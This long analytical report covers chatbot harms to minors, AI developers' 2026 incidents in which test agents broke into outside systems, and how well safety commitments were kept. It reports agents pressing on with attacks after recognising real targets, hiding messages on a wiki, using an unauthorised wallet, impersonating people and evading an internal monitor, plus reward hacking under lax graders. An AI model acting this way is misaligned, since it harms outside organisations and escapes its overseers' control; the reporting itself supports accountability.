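In a 2025 experiment, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, a problem that also affects studies of Instagram.

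None of this evidence measures children well. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, the experiment excluded minors, and OpenAI's estimates did not separate teenagers from other users. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Duffy cites. There is good evidence that chatbot use is common and that severe cases exist, but no reliable estimate of how often chatbots seriously harm children.

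### Four years instead of twelve

The best argument that companies have improved is that they acted sooner this time. The Associated Press's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) observes that AI companies have moved somewhat faster than social networks did, perhaps because regulators and the public are now more alert.

| Product | Starting point | Protection | Delay |
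|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Meta bought it in 2012 | Teen Accounts, 2024 | 12 years |
| ChatGPT | Launched in November 2022 | Teen accounts, August 2026 | Nearly 4 years |
| Character.AI | Launched in 2022 | No open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | About 3 years |

OpenAI forbids romantic chats on teen accounts, along with any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings for the user. Each company had taken smaller steps before the dates in the table, so the delays are only a rough measure.

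OpenAI was quicker than Instagram, even if we count the total years that people spent using each product during its delay. ChatGPT did spread much faster than Facebook had, as Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin pointed out in 2023, so a four-year delay can expose more people now than it would have in 2012. But Instagram had more than a billion monthly users for the last six years of its delay, whereas ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users only in October 2025.

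A better objection is that OpenAI should have moved even faster. Meta had to discover many of Instagram's problems, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT after Meta's research had become public and could have included age checks and parental controls from the start. Twelve years is also a very low standard. A child who was 13 when the chatbot launched was almost 17 when ChatGPT got teen accounts.

Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team and left the company in 2019, thinks the industry is repeating the mistakes of social media. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development and warned that AI could harm children even more than social media has. According to Claims Journal, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic could check ages more strictly, and that Google could easily let people turn off the AI answers in its search engine. He conceded that these steps might reduce usage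 or profits in the short term.

OpenAI replied that it already uses signals from accounts and behavior to identify minors. Google said parents can block a child's access to its search engine entirely, a much less targeted measure than the one Siegel proposed. Siegel had just started leading an institute that assesses AI products for children, so he has a professional interest in the subject, although the institute's backers include Anthropic and the foundation that controls OpenAI. His prediction may be wrong, but the precautions he named are modest, and they were still missing or incomplete four years after ChatGPT's launch.

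### The four questions

Italy's regulator warned about companion chatbots and minors a year before Setzer died. OpenAI knew about sycophancy before its April 2025 update, and it knew from Bing Chat about trouble in long conversations. Meta's safety staff reportedly objected in 2024, and consumer groups complained about xAI's image generator four months before the scandal. These people and organizations described the kinds of harm that plaintiffs and regulators later alleged, though none of them predicted a particular death.

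The precautions ranged from nearly free to expensive. Meta could have deleted the offending rules at once, and OpenAI could have delayed its update to test it for flattery. Character.AI faced a harder choice, because users who said they were minors held about a tenth of its American accounts and the company was already losing money. Stricter age checks would also have required adults to give up some privacy.

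OpenAI withdrew its bad update within days but took years to build teen accounts. Character.AI imposed a strict limit only after several families sued. Meta removed its rules when a reporter asked about them, and xAI restricted Grok in stages as governments intervened.

The evidence of what the companies did is strong, since OpenAI and Meta admitted their main errors and Grok posted its pictures publicly. Those pictures also clearly harmed the people in them. The evidence that chatbots caused particular suicides is more limited. The messages to Setzer are disturbing and may well have contributed to his death, but his family's case ended in a settlement, and courts have not yet established how much weight to give such messages among the other causes of a suicide.

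## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of organizations that had not agreed to take part. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. The companies kept records of each step, so it is much easier to establish what the agents did than how far chatbots contributed to suicides.

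The known damage was small, but these incidents bear more directly on the track-record argument than any earlier case because they involve frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and systems that acted largely on their own.

### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can hack. It gives a model a fictional company to attack and a secret to retrieve from one of the company's machines. It turns off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do without them. Such a test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

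An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests that went wrong. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until July.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to begin searching the records of 141,006 test runs on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

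The search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It described all four incidents on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | Disclosed | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
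|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July 30 | Broke into a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 30 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | July 30 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually recognized that they were real and stopped |
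| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | September 9 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

### The missing checks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied mostly on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Nobody checked before each test that the machines were offline. The instructions did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it usually just had software review a sample of the records afterward.

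These checks would have taken little effort, since Anthropic found three break-ins in about a day once it looked. If somebody had promptly read the January records, which contained a clear warning, Anthropic could probably have prevented the other incidents, which began in April. Uber had made a similar mistake when its supervisors rarely watched the recordings that showed operators on their phones.

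In April Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it paused most new features. Also in April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them for flaws. Anthropic took these expensive precautions before it knew about any of the break-ins. But it overlooked tests in its security work, especially those in other firms' environments. Microsoft had left a similar gap when it automated key replacement for business accounts but not for consumer ones.

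Since July, Anthropic has added software that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It has asked outside testers to run hacking tests offline by default, confirm before each evaluation that the test is offline, and monitor the runs live. It has also asked them to tell a model that it must not use the internet, instead of saying it has no connection.

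### More than a bad connection

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It said Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it largely withdrew that explanation. It now believed the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task.

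Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models misbehaved about 30 percent of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what they would do elsewhere.

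The faulty connection was only part of the problem. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so disconnecting the machines is not enough, and agents also need to refrain from breaking into systems they can reach. Anthropic thinks such break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't normally tell Claude to attack something and the usual safeguards are on.

Anthropic corrected its explanation within six weeks, even though the new one made its product look worse. Microsoft took about six months to correct its account of the stolen signing key.

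### OpenAI's 19 cases

The Hugging Face break-in differs from Anthropic's incidents because OpenAI had tried to seal its test environment, and the models got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. A careful company could have made that mistake. OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the break-in in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

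OpenAI's silence about another incident is harder to defend. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki, using it as a private message board. Outside researchers revealed this in early September. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The article also cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks.

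Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face break-in, whether it knew of similar cases (Fortune, 2026). Two days after reporting his complaint, Fortune (2026) described new data showing that the agents had reached 12 more websites. OpenAI had acknowledged other targets but had given details only about Hugging Face.

On September 16, OpenAI published reports on six more cases of AI misbehavior and promised to disclose such behavior systematically. It also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

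By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, from January to October 6. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most had happened in May or June and that the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. Not all of the cases were break-ins. In one case from June, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. The agent's written reasoning included a question about whether this was ethical, but the agent went ahead. A second AI model, which was grading the work, did not consistently mark the behavior as a problem.

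That grader may help explain why agents behave this way. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has suggested that OpenAI's automated graders rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would make an agent more likely to cheat again. An Anthropic experiment gives this idea some support. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack outside systems in simulations. Developers can therefore reduce the danger before any hacking test by checking what behavior their training rewards.

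OpenAI says it now keeps models off the live internet during training and evaluation and monitors all of that activity for misbehavior. According to a report by Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the company also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger training run while it added safeguards.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government learned of one incident three months after it happened. Early on June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

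Documents that a minister released to parliament in November trace the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tips about security flaws. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

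The Australian government was slow too, but it took nine days, whereas OpenAI had taken 83 days to send the email. Finding one break-in among billions of runs is difficult, which may excuse much of the time before August 12. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew whose system its agent had entered.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Victims or the public learned of it |
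|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first incident | January | August | By September 9 |
| Claude, other three | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Early September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October |

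Anthropic told victims within days of finding the first three incidents, whereas OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia. Both companies took much longer to notice what their agents had done than to report it. If the agents had caused more serious damage, the victims would have needed that warning far sooner.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

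### Meta and a government laboratory

In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a test. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Irregular had been running this test too, and that Meta likewise blamed a mistaken internet connection. So Anthropic and Meta had both trusted the same contractor to keep a dangerous test offline, and neither had caught the error. Meta promised a report after its investigation.

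On August 4, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, with some safeguards off. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

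The institute had no product to launch or competitor to beat, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain these incidents. Testers in both government and companies seem to have underestimated how far an agent might go to complete a task.

### What governments did

Australia announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator. Companies will have to report incidents quickly, allow independent checks of their models and meet security standards, or face significant penalties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government has also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach violated any existing Australian law.

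In October the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that the companies could face fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. The Commission has said only that it is assessing their replies.

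The European Union's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risk. The case for exempting research is weaker when a product can hurt outsiders before its release, as Uber's test car did, and an agent with an internet connection can reach far more people than a car can.

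### Carelessness, or tests that did their job?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents were mainly failures of containment, and that security practices known for three decades still decide the outcome. The details of the Anthropic and Meta cases support this. Checking whether a machine is online is one of the most basic precautions, and the companies were testing for an ability they considered dangerous. The criticism fits the Hugging Face incident less well because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, although OpenAI did not monitor all its training and evaluation until after the summer.

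The companies can reply that tests exist to reveal dangerous behavior before a model's release, and that these tests revealed some of that behavior while the harm was small. Disclosure also worked as a precaution. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic discovered the January incident while preparing those records for METR. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have continued running tests on machines connected to the internet.

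Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether Anthropic's July disclosure was partly marketing, since a model that can break into companies sounds powerful. Marketing may have been a side benefit then, but it doesn't explain the September report well, because in that report Anthropic told customers that its models had behaved worse than it first thought.

A larger weakness in the companies' defense is that nobody noticed the break-ins while the tests of the models' hacking ability were running. Anthropic found them later by searching old records, and it admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Luck also helped keep the harm small. The repository's own security system removed Mythos 5's malicious software after about an hour. The research model stopped by itself in the original incident, but it kept attacking in most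 of Anthropic's reruns.

These companies do test their technology before using it, as Steven Pinker says engineers do, but here the testing itself caused the harm. They skipped simple precautions while running dangerous tests, which is strong evidence that they were careless in the months before July. Both have behaved better since then, Anthropic more so than OpenAI. Anthropic searched for incidents that no victim had reported and published them within a week, while OpenAI kept at least one incident to itself until outsiders exposed it.

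### The four questions

The developers had general warnings from their own work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, includes 21 incidents of agents misbehaving that Anthropic had described in reports on its models. When employees used a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI had seen new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Nobody is known to have told Anthropic or Meta that Irregular's machines were online. The most specific warning was the January break-in, but Anthropic's record of it went unread for months.

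Checking the connection and stating which targets were off-limits would have cost almost nothing. Continuous monitoring takes more computing power and staff, though Anthropic could evidently afford it. Pausing training is much more expensive for a company racing its competitors, but none of the checks missing from Anthropic's tests required a long pause.

OpenAI paused employees' access to its long-task model after those failures, and Anthropic spent heavily on security in the spring, but neither step prevented the break-ins. Both companies added stronger monitoring and isolation only after July, and accepted delays to do so. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to investigate.

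The evidence that the agents broke into outside systems is very strong, because the developers admitted it and had detailed records. The known harm is mainly stolen credentials and data, some deleted records and the victims' cleanup work. It is less certain why the models persisted, since Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. The count may be incomplete, because it depends largely on companies searching their own records, and Anthropic's first search missed a case.

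## What AI developers promised and what they did

In July 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous hacking abilities. Three years later, they disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. The 2023 promise was a voluntary commitment, a public safety promise that no law enforces. AI developers have made many more since 2023.

Promises are useful evidence because a developer that promises a precaution has more or less conceded that the precaution is available and that it can afford it. Critics of YouTube had to argue both points. Anyone can also compare the promise with what the company did. The leading developers have mostly kept promises to publish information about their models. They have been less reliable about promises that would have taken computing power away from products or delayed a launch.

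### Three agreements with governments

Seven companies made the first White House commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to share information about risks, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

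At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below set limits. This is the strongest promise in these agreements, although each company sets its own limits.

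The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). It calls for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It also covers protection against unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), the problem that the break-ins had exposed that summer.

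The Accord had no dates at first, but in December the companies agreed to some. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
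| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. But a company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The pledges also remain voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

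### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best check on whether companies kept those commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every indicator using each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

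The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company acted. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some of the 16 barely develop models of their own. Other scores are too high. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made sound and pictures, partly because companies whose models produce neither got full credit.

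The individual indicators reveal more than the average. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, but such reporting also serves as advertising. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams enough authority or resources, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed anything, because a company might have taken the same steps anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. They suspect that the commitments fit the early signers' existing practices better. The White House never set up a way to monitor compliance, so volunteers at three universities assessed it.

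### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies against a higher standard than their own promises. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute then averaged the experts' grades.

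| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe. The low grades in this category partly reflect the choice of reviewers, who included Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Both have warned about such catastrophes for years, and a reader who shares Steven Pinker's doubts would give those low grades little weight. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

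The index is more persuasive on facts that anyone can check. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. The institute also urged Mistral, another Seoul signer, to publish a full framework.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause when risks became too high. It took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. All four companies had promised in Seoul to hold back models whose risks they couldn't control, and that promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that depends on what competitors do.

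The reviewers considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, before any of the break-ins became public, so their grades do not reflect the break-ins or the precautions that followed them.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made its best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Though nobody had demanded it, the company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

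OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

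The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes the shortfall hard to calculate. One person told Fortune that the company had never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year (Quartz). The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 250 a year later. On the stricter reading, it had promised the team 20 units a year, or 8 percent of the later total. On the looser reading, it had promised 5 units a year, or 2 percent. So a team with 2 percent of the total might have received everything OpenAI promised on the looser reading, though few readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected so little.

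OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had been for AI safety in general. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described the computing power as a contribution to controlling superintelligence. If OpenAI had published yearly figures for that computing power, it could have refuted the accusation or admitted the shortfall.

### Safety reports that came late

The 2023 commitments included publishing a safety report with every significant new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the 2023 ones, released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August.

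OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. The commitments partly support this reasoning, because they covered only models more powerful than the best ones already available. But if a company decides for itself which models are significant, it can avoid reporting on any of them.

A delay of a few weeks probably did little damage in these cases. But the report is supposed to tell people about a model's dangers before they rely on it, and writing one costs very little compared with training the model. The companies had usually done much of the testing already.

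### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of model capability. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

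Anthropic made this promise voluntarily and has revised the policy eight times since. The table draws on Anthropic's change log (2026) and on *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a close analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broadened a clause that let Anthropic relax safeguards if a competitor lacked them; allowed six months between tests instead of three |
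| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause; added regular risk reports and a list of public goals |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remained free to pause; gave an oversight trust the power to request outside reviews; revised a weapons threshold |

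Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Some of Anthropic's changes to the policy were harmless or made it clearer. The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that the company first had to apply the standard. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

Dropping the pause was the most important change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for abandoning that approach. It had expected clear thresholds, but its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, and those results did not prove that the models could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available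 by the time the trials ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some protections that later models might need were also beyond any single company. One example was security against the most capable spy agencies, which the research organization RAND considers impossible at present.

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to a very expensive delay.

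Many critics regard the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency. Yet they ended up more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought it better to be honest about that than to pretend otherwise.

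Anthropic did not literally violate its pause commitment, because it withdrew the promise before it required a pause. It also kept its existing safeguards. But people value a promise to pause because it is supposed to hold even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already knew about its rivals when it wrote the policy, so competition in 2026 was no surprise. The policy included a clause about competitors, but Anthropic let many people believe that the commitment was firmer than it was.

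On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, judging by the models it expected to build rather than those it had (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Under version 3.0, the company's new policy, meeting the threshold mainly obliged it to pursue goals on its own public list.

Twenty days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It thus voluntarily did part of what it had once promised. But under a pause in releases, the company can still use new models for its own research, which is where the doubling would happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt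 to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants laws that would limit its speed.

Anthropic has kept several of its newer promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, as the revised policy required. It also met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them, about three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)). Anthropic set that goal and judged its own success, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

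### When developers held back

Developers have sometimes delayed or restricted models, either on their own initiative or because a government intervened.

| Step | Date | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages | 2019 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations | April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models | June 2026 | The US government |
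| OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| OpenAI paused training of Astra for two weeks | 2026 | OpenAI, after seeing signs of misalignment |
| Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models | November 2026 | Anthropic |

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full version to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse." Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and two of them built their own copy before the full release.

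GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, but OpenAI could not be sure of that in February. The nine-month delay did the company little harm because it had no product to sell. The episode is a good example of a company taking a precaution without pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with billions of dollars in revenue at stake.

The restrictions of 2026 are more relevant because the companies had much more to lose. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It gave access to organizations that could use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Limited access also made the model sound impressive, and Anthropic could still charge for it, so caution and commercial interest conflicted less sharply than they do when a company stops training.

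OpenAI gave up more when it paused Astra. thezvi quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." OpenAI had earlier taken the smaller step of suspending employees' access to its long-task model, which it restored after adding tests and safeguards. OpenAI made both decisions after it saw problems but before it released the models to the public.

### Letting outsiders in

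Most of the evidence about these promises comes from the companies that made them, but outside assessors could change that. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can remove narrow categories of sensitive information from the assessors' reports but cannot stop them from publishing.

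Amodei describes this step as voluntary, and no law required it, but Anthropic took it under some pressure, after the break-ins had damaged its reputation. The comparison with banks is also generous, since a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only tell the public what it found.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI chose these arrangements too, after its main competitor made a similar offer and the Accord called for independent audits. This is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice makes its competitors look bad until they copy it.

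An earlier inspection had shown how useful such access can be. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid the monitor. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A scorecard based on published documents could not have found this gap, which OpenAI has since closed for its most capable models.

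### What the law now requires

Some promises have become legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

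Both laws let companies decide much of what goes into their frameworks. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can change it if it explains why. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law, so its more ambitious goals remain voluntary.

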